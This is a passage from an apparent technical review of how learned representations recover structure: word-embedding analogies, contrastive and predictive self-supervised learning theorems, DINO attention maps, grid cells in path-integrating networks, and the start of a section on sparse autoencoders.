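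The 2016 paper introduced another method, which looks for pairs of words with offsets parallel to the one from "man" to "woman". A word paired with itself has no offset and scores zero, so "doctor" again has practically no chance of being the answer. The answer also depends on the size of the vocabulary. At the original threshold for how close the paired words must be, Nissim and colleagues got "nurse" with the 25,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000.

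The people reading the results added to the problem. In one study of racial bias, researchers accidentally ran their queries backwards. They still found an analogy that seemed to confirm the bias they were looking for, because they had searched down the list of answers until they reached a suitable one.

The vectors still encode human biases, as Nissim and colleagues stress, and other measures reveal them. The answer "doctor" is poor evidence of fairness, because without the rule that excludes query words, the program returns one of them for almost any question.

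### Parallel offsets against a shuffled null

A better test is whether the offsets of true pairs are closer to parallel than those of false pairs. Fournier and colleagues kept the words of each relation but shuffled the partners, so that France might go with Beijing and China with Paris. Their *pairing consistency* score is the probability that two true offsets are closer to parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is the maximum. The table gives their results for word2vec.

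| Type of relation | Example | Accuracy, query words barred | Accuracy, query words allowed | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student, students | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.85 |
| Derivation | create, recreate | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
| Encyclopedic | Athens, Greece | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.56 |
| Lexicographic | sofa, couch | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.54 |

The grammatical relations pass clearly. The encyclopedic ones, which include capitals and male–female pairs, are on average only a little above chance. (Allowing the query words doesn't hurt them, probably because some right answers are query words. If snow is to white as sugar is to something, the standard rule excludes "white".)

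Parallel offsets alone would have been misleading. If countries occupy one region of the space and cities another, the offset from any country to any city points in roughly the same direction. Offsets for randomly matched pairs from mismatched encyclopedic categories had an average cosine of 0.26, higher than the 0.20 for real relations.

Word embeddings do have additive structure for some relations, but accuracy on analogies is a bad measure of it. Accuracy and pairing consistency can even rank embeddings in opposite orders. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge as well as text, got only 36 per cent of inflections right on the standard test, about half of word2vec's score, but its pairing consistency was higher, at 0.92.

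### Circles, trees and language models

More recent work avoids the nearest-word test by using co-occurrence to predict the shapes that groups of word vectors should form, then comparing these with the learned vectors. If the PMI of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, each row of the PMI table is the previous row shifted by one place, and its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves completes one cycle a year and places the months on a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in Wikipedia embeddings and in the internal vectors of a large language model.

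The circle also survives when the direct evidence, every month–month entry, is removed from a table for 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order ("May" was excluded as ambiguous). A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words were not, so words such as "ski" and "beach" evidently also carry information about the calendar.

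Hierarchies produce a different pattern. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a bird is an animal. Words closer together in this tree co-occur more often on average. Take "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", and suppose the co-occurrence score is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 within plants or within animals, and 0.1 between them. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3. The pattern (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates birds from fish, has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broad division therefore comes before the finer ones. The paper proves this order for perfectly regular binary trees whenever the score is positive and decreases with distance in the tree.

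To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors matched the prediction far better than they did with shuffled labels, both in word2vec and in the output word vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model.

The match does not prove that Gemma's geometry comes from counts of word pairs, since a model that learned the taxonomy in some other way might arrange the words similarly. Karkada and colleagues also found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which a fixed table of pair counts can't explain. But the match weakens one argument for a special mechanism. Kiho Park and colleagues had proposed that language models keep "bird" and "animal" separately adjustable, which would make the step from "animal" to "bird" perpendicular to the "animal" direction.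 The step is nearly perpendicular in Gemma, but it is also nearly perpendicular in vectors that Nava and Wyart built from their co-occurrence formula alone.

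## Self-supervised image models and the factors they recover

Word2vec learns from pairs of words that occur near each other. For image models, researchers make pairs by randomly altering each photograph twice, for example by cropping it, flipping it or shifting its colours. *Contrastive learning* trains a network to give these two *views* similar vectors and to give views of different photographs dissimilar ones. This training uses no labels, yet a linear classifier can often identify the object in a picture from its vector alone.

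### The InfoNCE loss

The usual proxy objective is called InfoNCE. For a view x, a second view x̃ of the same photograph and M other images x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻, it is the average of

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ].

Here f is the encoder, which turns an image into a vector of length 1, so each dot product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for x from M + 1 candidates.

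Suppose there is one other image, τ is 0.5, and x has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the other image. The fraction is 6.05/(6.05 + 1.22) = 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If an encoder gave every image the same vector, the two views would agree perfectly, but the fraction would be ½ and the loss 0.69. The loss includes other images to rule out this trivial solution.

As with word embeddings, only dot products enter the loss, so it leaves the rotation of the vectors open.

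### When the encoder inverts the renderer

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, contrastive training recovers the factors behind an image up to a rotation or reflection and a constant scale. The proof assumes that a renderer g produces each image from a list of factors z, that these factors are uniformly distributed on the surface of a sphere, and that different factors always give different images. The factors z̃ of the second view follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around z, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), which spreads equally in every direction on the sphere. If the encoder f is flexible enough, the number of other images goes to infinity and training reaches the minimum, then f(g(z)) = Az, where A is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant.

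In the proof, h(z) is the vector that the encoder gives to the image with factors z. The true distribution of the second view is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so how often one image appears as the second view of another measures the distance between their factors. With very many other images, the loss becomes, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between this distribution and the encoder's version of it, which is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ). Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, which makes h(z)·h(z̃) a fixed multiple of z·z̃ for every pair. The map h therefore preserves all angles, which only rotations and reflections of a sphere do.

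In a simulation where a random neural network rendered observations from ten-dimensional factors, a linear regression on the learned vectors explained 99.4 per cent of the variance in the factors, compared with 67 per cent for a regression on the raw observations. The result barely changed when the views were scattered differently or the factors were not uniform. The fit fell sharply when the factors were packed more tightly than the views, because a second view was then no closer to the first than an unrelated image was.

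Individual factors are harder to recover. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that the encoder can find them, up to order, sign and scale. The proof assumes that the factors fill a bounded region, such as a box, and that both the scatter of the views and the loss use a distance that changes under rotation, such as the sum of absolute differences. The average correlation with the true factors dropped from about 99 to 58 per cent when the scatter was bell-shaped and the encoder's outputs were unbounded.

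Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true factors behind an ordinary photograph are unknown. We therefore can't check whether those factors are uniform on a sphere, whether the views scatter evenly around them, or whether different scenes always produce different pictures. Even scatter is the least plausible of these conditions. Reizinger and colleagues point out that it doesn't describe large crops, which are very important in practice. It doesn't describe horizontal flips either, since a flip reverses an object's direction but leaves its colour unchanged.

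### How the alterations choose the factors

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, start from the more realistic assumption that some factors never change between views. They call these *content* and the rest *style*. Their theorem covers an objective that rewards agreement between views and also rewards the encoder for spreading its outputs as widely as possible, which InfoNCE does approximately. If the output has as many dimensions as there are content factors, then at the minimum it holds all the information about content and none that comes from style alone. Any dependence on style would make the two views disagree, and any loss of content would reduce the spread.

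The factors may depend on one another, which ICA doesn't allow. But the theorem guarantees recovery of the content factors only as a block, so the output can be any invertible function of them.

Random recolouring shows how an alteration removes a factor. Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of red cars, blue cars, red mugs and blue mugs. One possible code records only shape, with cars at (1, 0) and mugs at (−1, 0). Another records both properties, with ±0.71 for shape in the first coordinate and ±0.71 for colour in the second. With τ = 1 and very many other images, the loss, apart from a constant, is

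−(average similarity of two views) + (average of log mean exp(similarity to other images)).

For the shape-only code, two views always agree, so the first term is −1. Other images have similarity 1 or −1 equally often, so the second term is log[(e + 1/e)/2] = 0.43, and the total is −0.57. For the code with colour, the similarities to other images are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the second term falls to 0.24. If the alterations don't change colour, the first term is still −1 and the total is −0.76, which is lower and therefore better than the shape-only code's total.

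If each view is instead red or blue at random, the colour coordinates of two views agree only half the time, so their average similarity drops to 0.5. The code with colour then has a loss of −0.26, while the shape-only code still has a loss of −0.57. Reducing the weight on colour keeps lowering the loss until the weight reaches zero. Red and blue cars then share a vector, and no classifier that receives only that vector can separate them, though it could still guess red if most cars in the collection were red. Similarly, in a simulation where content influenced style, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict 80 per cent of the variance in style from the learned vectors.

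They also trained a network on rendered scenes with known factors, using different alterations. The table gives the accuracy for the object's class (chance is about 0.14) and the fraction of variance explained for the other factors.

| Alteration | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
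| Both | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Class never changes between views, so by the theorem it should be recovered in every row. With crops alone, however, the background colour was enough to match the views, and the network made little use of the object. It learned the class reliably only when the alterations made the easier cues unreliable. Position was preserved better under the combined alterations than under crops alone, so operations on pixels don't correspond neatly to factors.

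The alterations made to training images are a form of hidden supervision. People who want to recognise objects choose crops and colour shifts because they already know that a cropped, tinted dog is still a dog. When a network groups dogs together, the grouping is partly a result of that choice. The same colour shifts could erase the redness that separates a ripe tomato from an unripe one, and von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care with medical images.

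Zimmermann's theorem requires every factor to vary between views, whereas von Kügelgen's requires some to stay fixed. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Loss Is Not Enough* that when some factors stay fixed, a distorted copy of the factors achieves a lower InfoNCE loss than any rotation of them. Shrinking the factors that vary brings the two views closer together, just as reducing the weight on colour did in the example. In simulations with five renderers, linear recovery fell from almost perfect to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of them, and to 0.72 for the fifth. Encoders designed as the inverse of the renderer raised it to at least 0.88 wherever such an inverse was available. But building such an encoder requires knowing the renderer, which is unknown for photographs.

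### Equal losses, unequal representations

Even with sensible alterations, a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful representation. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. The alteration multiplies all the other entries by the same random number between 0 and 1. This seems sensible because it shrinks the irrelevant entries and leaves the relevant ones unchanged.

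But fading an entry doesn't change its sign, so every view still reveals which input it came from. Because views of different inputs never coincide, nothing in the loss determines which inputs should be neighbours. If an encoder gives each photograph its own vector, swapping the vectors of a cat and a lorry doesn't change the loss, so repeated swaps can thoroughly mix cats and lorries while the loss stays the same.

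| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, well arranged | 4.939 | 100% |
| Best possible, badly arranged | 4.939 | 50% |
| Flexible network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Flexible network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Saunshi and colleagues constructed the first two representations by hand and trained the other three. The linear map had the worst loss but nearly the best accuracy, because it is too simple to represent the bad arrangements. Weight decay raised the flexible network's accuracy by 15 points with almost no change in the loss.

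Real photographs seem close to this situation. Saunshi and colleagues applied standard alterations to the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and trained a classifier to tell which of 5,000 photographs of the same class each altered view came from. It was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time, so views of different photographs hardly overlap. On a finite collection, then, something other than the loss must lead the model to group two photographs of dogs. This is consistent with Zimmermann's theorem, which assumes a continuous supply of images with no gaps between them.

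The architecture is one candidate. In another test, the researchers added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image, which identified the image and survived the alterations. Two architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, used these pixels to reach a very low loss, and their accuracy at recognising objects fell almost to chance. A ResNet, which is built from small filters that slide across the image, did not use the pixels. Its loss was higher, but it still recognised the objects. With the standard alterations and no added pixels, all three architectures did about equally well. This similarity doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, because a low loss did not guarantee good accuracy even on these standard images. When the researchers modified a ResNet's training adversarially, it reached a low loss but recognised objects poorly.

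HaoChen and Ma (2022) formalize this in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. A network of limited capacity recovers the clusters in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others, so its limits help to select the readable solution.

### From contrast to classification and prediction

In their 2025 position paper, Reizinger and colleagues call for an identifiability theory tested against how people actually train these models. The existing theorems assume infinite data and a perfectly minimised loss. They leave out initialisation, batch size and unfinished training, and barely cover architecture. They also don't explain why practitioners get better results by discarding the network's last layers after training. The proposed theory, Singular Identifiability Theory, is so far a research programme without a central theorem.

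One extension concerns ordinary supervised classifiers. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that the factors of each class c scatter around a centre v_c, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). If two classes are equally common, the log odds between them are

κ(v_c − v_c′)·z.

A standard classifier computes its log odds as (w_c − w_c′)·f(x), where w_c holds the weights for class c. When training succeeds, the two expressions are equal for every pair of classes. If the classes are numerous and varied enough, f(x) must then be a linear function of z, even though the classifier was trained only to predict the class. The labels needn't mean anything to people, and the proof starts from a method that treats every photograph as its own class. The proof also assumes that the classes are round clouds of equal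 width, which is no easier to check than the assumptions about views.

Predictive methods drop the comparison with other images. One of them, LeJEPA, minimises the squared distance between the vectors of two views while keeping the overall distribution of vectors close to a standard Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that it recovers independent Gaussian factors up to a rotation or reflection when the second view has factors

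z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise. Suppose ρ = 0.9. A coordinate equal to a factor z has a correlation of 0.9 between the views. One equal to (z² − 1)/√2 has a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one of 0.9³ = 0.73. Any bending of the factors therefore makes the views agree less, and the best code is a straight one.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent factors and additive noise, only Gaussian factors guarantee this linear recovery. This is consistent with ICA's failure on Gaussian sources, though the two results seem opposed. In both cases, Gaussian factors leave the rotation undetermined, but here they also ensure that the code is linear in the factors.

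Klindt and colleagues tested the converse on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, the encoder recovered 95 per cent of the variance. When the angles came from an arm controlled by a trained program, it never recovered more than 50 per cent. Those movements broke several of the assumptions at once, so the distribution of the angles may not be the only cause of the drop. They concede that nobody can tell from observations alone whether real-world factors are Gaussian, but they argue that many useful factors are sums of small influences, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

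In a film of a ball bouncing through falling snow, the ball's path is partly random and the snow is entirely random, so it isn't obvious how a network that learns by prediction could keep one and drop the other. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, prove that it can keep the ball. Earlier frames carry information about where the ball is now, but none about the present snowflakes beyond what the ball's position already gives. If the signal s follows a Gaussian distribution around its predicted value and training reaches the optimum, then s = Az + b, where z is the learned vector. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network discards the snow if the vector has room for it.

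In a simulation of a hopping robot with random colours and background noise, predictive models encoded the robot's state in a way that linear regression could recover. Models that also had to reconstruct the image did not encode the state this way, and they encoded parts of the noise. Reconstruction error counts every pixel, so a model can reduce it by encoding the background noise.

### Object outlines in DINO's attention maps

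All these theorems leave at least a rotation undetermined, but one well-known result avoids the problem because people read it directly on the image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron et al., 2021) introduced DINO, a method that trains a vision transformer without labels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, gives each patch a vector called a token, and adds one more token to summarise the whole image. In each layer, every token collects information from the others in proportion to *attention* weights, and several "heads" compute such weights in parallel. The summary token's weights in the last layer form a map of the image, and in DINO these maps often trace the outline of the main object.

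DINO trains one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The student receives both small and large crops of a photograph, and the teacher receives only large ones. Nothing in this objective refers to object outlines. But most training photographs have a prominent object, so matching a small crop to a large one probably favours attention to that object. The outlines would then also result from the choice of alterations, in this case cropping.

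To measure the effect, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60 per cent of the attention and compared them with hand-drawn outlines in the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. DINO scored 45.9 per cent, the same network trained with labels 27.3, and a network with random weights 22.0.

As a null model, the random network shows that a score in the twenties means little and that DINO's maps contain something learned in training. The maps are still rough outlines, and the example masks in the paper make them look better by showing the best head. Other self-supervised methods gave similar scores with the same architecture, so the effect isn't specific to DINO's loss. The supervised network's low score shows only that the outline is missing from this particular map. The information could be elsewhere in the network.

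Larger models can draw worse outlines. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found that the attention maps of DINOv2, DINO's successor, had bright specks in empty areas such as sky or plain walls. About 2 per cent of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, and these tokens absorbed much of the attention. The specks appeared only in large models after long enough training. They also occurred in transformers trained on labels or captions, but not in the original DINO.

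The researchers then tested what these tokens contained. A linear classifier could locate an ordinary patch within the image 42 per cent of the time, but an outlier only 23 per cent of the time. The outliers were more useful than ordinary patches for identifying what the whole image showed. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A reader who assumed that the map showed what matters in the scene would have misread those patches.

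To fix this, they added a few extra tokens, called *registers*, that belong to no patch and the user discards at the end. After retraining, the outliers disappeared from the patches and the maps became smooth. On one benchmark, an algorithm that locates objects from the model's features succeeded 55 per cent of the time with DINOv2, up from 35 per cent but still short of the 62 per cent with the original DINO. Registers made the same algorithm slightly worse with a model trained on captions.

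In 2025, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that retraining isn't necessary. They traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and redirected those neurons' activity to an extra, untrained token while the finished model was running. This cleaned the maps much as retraining does.

DINOv3, a model with seven billion parameters released in 2025, included registers from the start, but its patch features still got worse at separating objects during long training, even as the model kept getting better at classifying whole images. The original objective was no longer enough to preserve fine detail at that scale, so DINOv3 added a loss term called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the same model.

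In 2026, Klindt and colleagues compared the DINO family with LeJEPA by training linear classifiers to predict annotated properties of photographs from each model's features. LeJEPA did best, even though DINOv2 and DINOv3 had trained on far more images. A model could do well on this test without producing a clean outline in any attention map.

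## Grid cells in networks trained to track position

Neuroscientists sometimes train a network on a task that an animal performs, then compare the network's units with the animal's neurons. If the two match, the task might explain why the brain has such neurons. But as with the edge filters that sparse coding learned, the match may have another cause.

The most disputed example concerns *grid cells*, which researchers discovered in 2005 in rats' entorhinal cortex, a region that feeds into the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor, in which every point has six equally distant neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into *modules*, within which the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. A rat has a handful of modules with different spacings. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which fire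 at only one or a few spots.

*Path integration* means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as people do when they cross a dark room. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews strong evidence that grid cells are used for path integration. In one experiment, removing certain receptors from mice disrupted their grid cells but spared other cells that respond to location, and the mice became worse at path integration. It is less clear why the brain uses hexagonal lattices to do this.

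### The networks of 2018

In the usual simulation, an animal wanders around a square arena. A recurrent network, whose feedback connections let it store information, receives the animal's starting point and then its velocity at each moment. Training minimises the error in the network's estimate of the animal's position. Researchers then map each unit's average activity at each location in the arena.

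In 2018, two groups found grid-like maps in networks trained to track position. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, also found units that responded to borders and to parallel bands. They suggested that such cells may be a natural and efficient way to represent space. Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If so, the task alone would explain grid cells.

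The maps resembled the brain's less than this suggests. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, point out that Cueva and Wei's lattices were square. They also compared Banino's units with a null model, random noise smoothed until it formed blobs. The units scored no higher than the noise on the usual *grid score*, which measures how closely a map matches the sixfold symmetry of a hexagonal lattice.

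This weakens other reports of grid cells too. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space, and took this as evidence that grids are an effective code. But if smoothed noise can look like a grid, their result could also mean that the test for grids is too easy to pass.

### How the targets produce a lattice

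Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular hexagonal maps by making two changes. They trained the network to output the activity of simulated place cells that are excited near one spot and suppressed in a ring around it (a *centre-surround* shape), and they prevented the hidden units from having negative activity.

One way to make a centre-surround shape is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one. At distance d from the cell's preferred spot, the target is

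p(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²),

where the α's set the heights of the bumps and the σ's their widths. If a single hidden unit has to reproduce all these targets with as little squared error as possible, its best map is the first principal component of the place cells' activity. When the place cells cover the floor evenly, the similarity between two positions depends only on the displacement between them. The principal components are then waves, for the same reason that the months of the year gave sine and cosine waves in word embeddings. The variance that each wave explains is proportional to its strength in p, which on a flat floor is

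[α_Eσ_E² exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_Iσ_I² exp(−σ_I²k²/2)]²,

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. The table evaluates this for σ_E = 12 cm and σ_I = 24 cm, dividing by σ_E⁴ and setting α_E to 1. In the "balanced" version, the wide bump is a quarter as high as the narrow one, so the two have equal volume.

| Wave | Plain Gaussian (α_I = 0) | Balanced difference (α_I = ¼) | Equal heights (α_I = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
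| Uniform activity | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 220 cm | 0.89 | 0.02 | 4.93 |
| 78 cm | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 30 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With plain Gaussian targets, the best map is uniform activity, which has no lattice. With a balanced difference of two Gaussians, the best maps are made of waves with wavelengths near 78 cm. These waves can run in any direction, so they form a ring when plotted by frequency and direction. Any mixture of them reconstructs the targets equally well, so the solution is again undetermined.

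The arena limits the choice of waves a little, because they have to fit between its walls. Broad place cells make the ring small, so it contains few waves that fit, mostly ones parallel to the walls. Two such waves at right angles make a square lattice. A larger ring allows many more waves, and their mixtures are irregular.

Requiring activity to be non-negative favours hexagonal patterns. When every pattern is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a single wave has a minimum of −1.41, and a square lattice made from two waves has a minimum of −2. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another can form a hexagonal lattice with a minimum of only −1.22, because their troughs never all coincide. The hexagonal lattice therefore needs the smallest upward shift to become non-negative.

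Sorscher and colleagues found the same results in three kinds of network. Broad place cell targets gave square lattices, centre-surround targets gave irregular maps, and centre-surround targets with a non-negativity constraint gave hexagonal maps. One of the networks received no velocity input and did no path integration, so its hexagonal maps must have come from the shape of the place cell targets and the constraint, although the paper presents the results as a link between path integration and grid cells.

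### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the activation function, the training algorithm and how the network had to report position. Most of the networks located the animal to within 10 cm. Few developed grid cells, even though a network counted if just one unit had a grid score above 0.8. The search concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, so it probably overstated how common grid cells are in such networks.

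Whether grids appeared depended on the form of the target. Networks that reported ordinary coordinates, polar coordinates or Gaussian place cells learned the task without developing grids. Grids appeared only with a narrow range of centre-surround targets. Earlier papers had described these targets as differences of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code computed a *difference of softmaxes*, which rescales each Gaussian so that its values across all the place cells add up to 1, making the two nearly balanced. When Schaeffer and colleagues used equal heights, the grids disappeared, as expected from the last column of the table.

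No lattices appeared outside the range of bump heights predicted by the theory. But only one of 1,086 runs with difference-of-Gaussian targets inside that range produced better grid scores than the difference of softmaxes did. Repeating that run with two other random seeds gave poor scores. The theory therefore seems to give a necessary condition but not a sufficient one.

Where grids did appear, the width of the target determined their spacing. The researchers had set the spacing when they chose the target, so the lattices were largely built in and their spacing couldn't count as a prediction about the brain. Almost every network also had only one module, whereas a rat has several, and the spacings of successive modules differ by a factor of about 1.4.

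The study also made the place cells more realistic by giving them several firing fields of varying widths. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but developed no grid cells.

Yet Aran Nayebi and colleagues had found that networks of this kind predicted activity in the entorhinal cortex of mice almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that this test favoured networks with more varied activity, because a linear regression can fit a recording more closely when it has more independent patterns to combine. Across the designs tested, networks whose activity had more effective dimensions did predict the mouse data better. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this correlation is not strong evidence for their explanation, but other groups found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

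### The reply and the rejoinders

Sorscher's group replied in November 2022. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group treated the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and maintained that the existing theory already covered the new results. The group also argued that grids are robust to the target's width and that Gaussian targets can produce lattices with the right settings.

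In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute both technical claims. The reply covered widths from 11 to 13 cm. They tested 8 to 20 cm and found that grids often vanished, even after they enlarged their networks to match those in the reply. The new code for Gaussian targets did produce lattices, but they were square. The code also used a different architecture and randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training, a technique called *dropout*. Reducing the dropout, or changing the learning rate or training algorithm, removed the lattices without harming position tracking.

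Non-negativity didn't have quite the effect the theory predicts. In recurrent networks with the best centre-surround targets, it raised scores for both hexagonal and square lattices, but more for square ones. Within the same network, some units had square maps and others had hexagonal ones.

Dorrell and Whittington find the dispute over tuning interesting but don't think it refutes the theory, since the brain could use the special parameters. Networks that need careful settings may still be good models of a brain that evolution has tuned. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that deep learning requires tuning, but they object that the crucial choices had nothing to do with path integration, so the appearance of grids doesn't show that path integration caused them.

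More seriously, nobody has observed such place cells. The theory requires the similarity between place cell activity at two positions to depend only on their displacement. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) examined recordings from 320 sessions and found that they departed significantly from this pattern. The test was strict, because its null consisted of idealised artificial cells, which real recordings would be unlikely to match exactly. The stronger evidence against the theory is that the leading components of the real data were not periodic, since the theory derives the lattice from periodic components.

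Place cells also do not appear to have a suppressed surround. It is absent from recordings of their firing and from published recordings of the voltage inside them, which would reveal suppression too weak to affect firing. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that the surround exists in the input that grid cells send to place cells. This version of the theory remains viable mainly because nobody can test it. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no technique that could measure the input from grid cells separately.

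### A code that is easy to update

Path integration does affect how the lattices in these networks are oriented. When researchers optimise only the reconstruction of centre-surround place cells, with non-negative activity, the hexagonal lattices form two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other. In the brain, all the lattices in a module have the same orientation. Dorrell and Whittington report that adding the path-integration task aligns the lattices in the networks too.

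A corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, shows why alignment helps. Suppose one module has three cells, each active at every third position, and another has four cells, each active at every fourth. Position 7 activates cell 1 in the first module and cell 3 in the second, the remainders after dividing 7 by 3 and by 4. One step to the right moves the activity by one cell in each module, to cells 2 and 0, the code for position 8. The same rule works everywhere in the corridor. If each cell fired at scattered positions instead, the network would have to learn a separate update for each combination of active cells.

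The code also needs only seven cells to distinguish 12 positions, while single-field place cells would need 12. But it is harder to read, because the summed activity of the two cells for position 7 is 2 at that position but still 1 at positions 1, 3, 4, 10 and 11. Removing these false responses takes a nonlinear step, such as a threshold.

Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes with and without each of these requirements. They kept activity non-negative, limited its total strength, and scored each code by how different it made distant positions. A code can keep raising its score on their linear measure by further separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. On the nonlinear measure, this stops helping once two positions are clearly distinct, so the code gains more by separating positions that are easy to confuse. The table gives the best code when neurons are scarce.

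| Measure of the code | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of aligned grid cells |

When neurons outnumber positions, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases, so grid cells are not the most efficient code for position in general. They become the best code when a limited number of neurons must also support path integration.

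This account is better supported than the claims of 2018 because removing either requirement changes the result in a specific way, and because it needs no centre-surround place cells. Schaeffer's group, one of its likeliest critics, added support in 2023 by training recurrent networks on path integration and objectives for a good position code, without place-cell targets, and obtaining several aligned modules. This confirmation isn't fully independent, because the only two models known to produce this result both use a nonlinear measure that Dorrell's group proposed. Theorists also built both models knowing what grid cells look like. The same kind of theory usually predicts regular lattices in three dimensions too, but real grid cells there seem to have randomly scattered fields.

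The account also does not explain *conjunctive cells*, which fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal faces in a particular direction. In hand-built models, these cells update the estimate of position. Each one receives activity from a grid cell and passes it to another whose lattice is shifted in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. Estimates of the connections between real neurons match this wiring, but no optimised model has reproduced it. The models that produce several modules use a different set of connection weights for each movement, so they have no separate cells that combine position with direction. In standard recurrent networks, units with striped maps update the estimate. These networks can track position without their grid cells, whereas mice with disrupted grid cells track it less well.

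## Sparse autoencoders on language models: how much true structure they recover

Unlike a grid cell, whose activity follows one pattern, a neuron in a language model is often *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to look for units that are easier to interpret. An SAE applies the 1996 method for photographs to a network's activations. Its proxy objective rewards rebuilding each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary.

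This section uses *feature* for a direction that the language model uses to represent a concept, and *latent* for a unit of the SAE. Many papers call both "features", which assumes that the SAE has recovered the model's features.

### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activity rises with the first feature and falls with either of the others, so the neuron doesn't correspond to any single feature. But if only one feature is active, the layer's activity points along that feature's direction, and anyone who knows the three directions can tell which feature it is.

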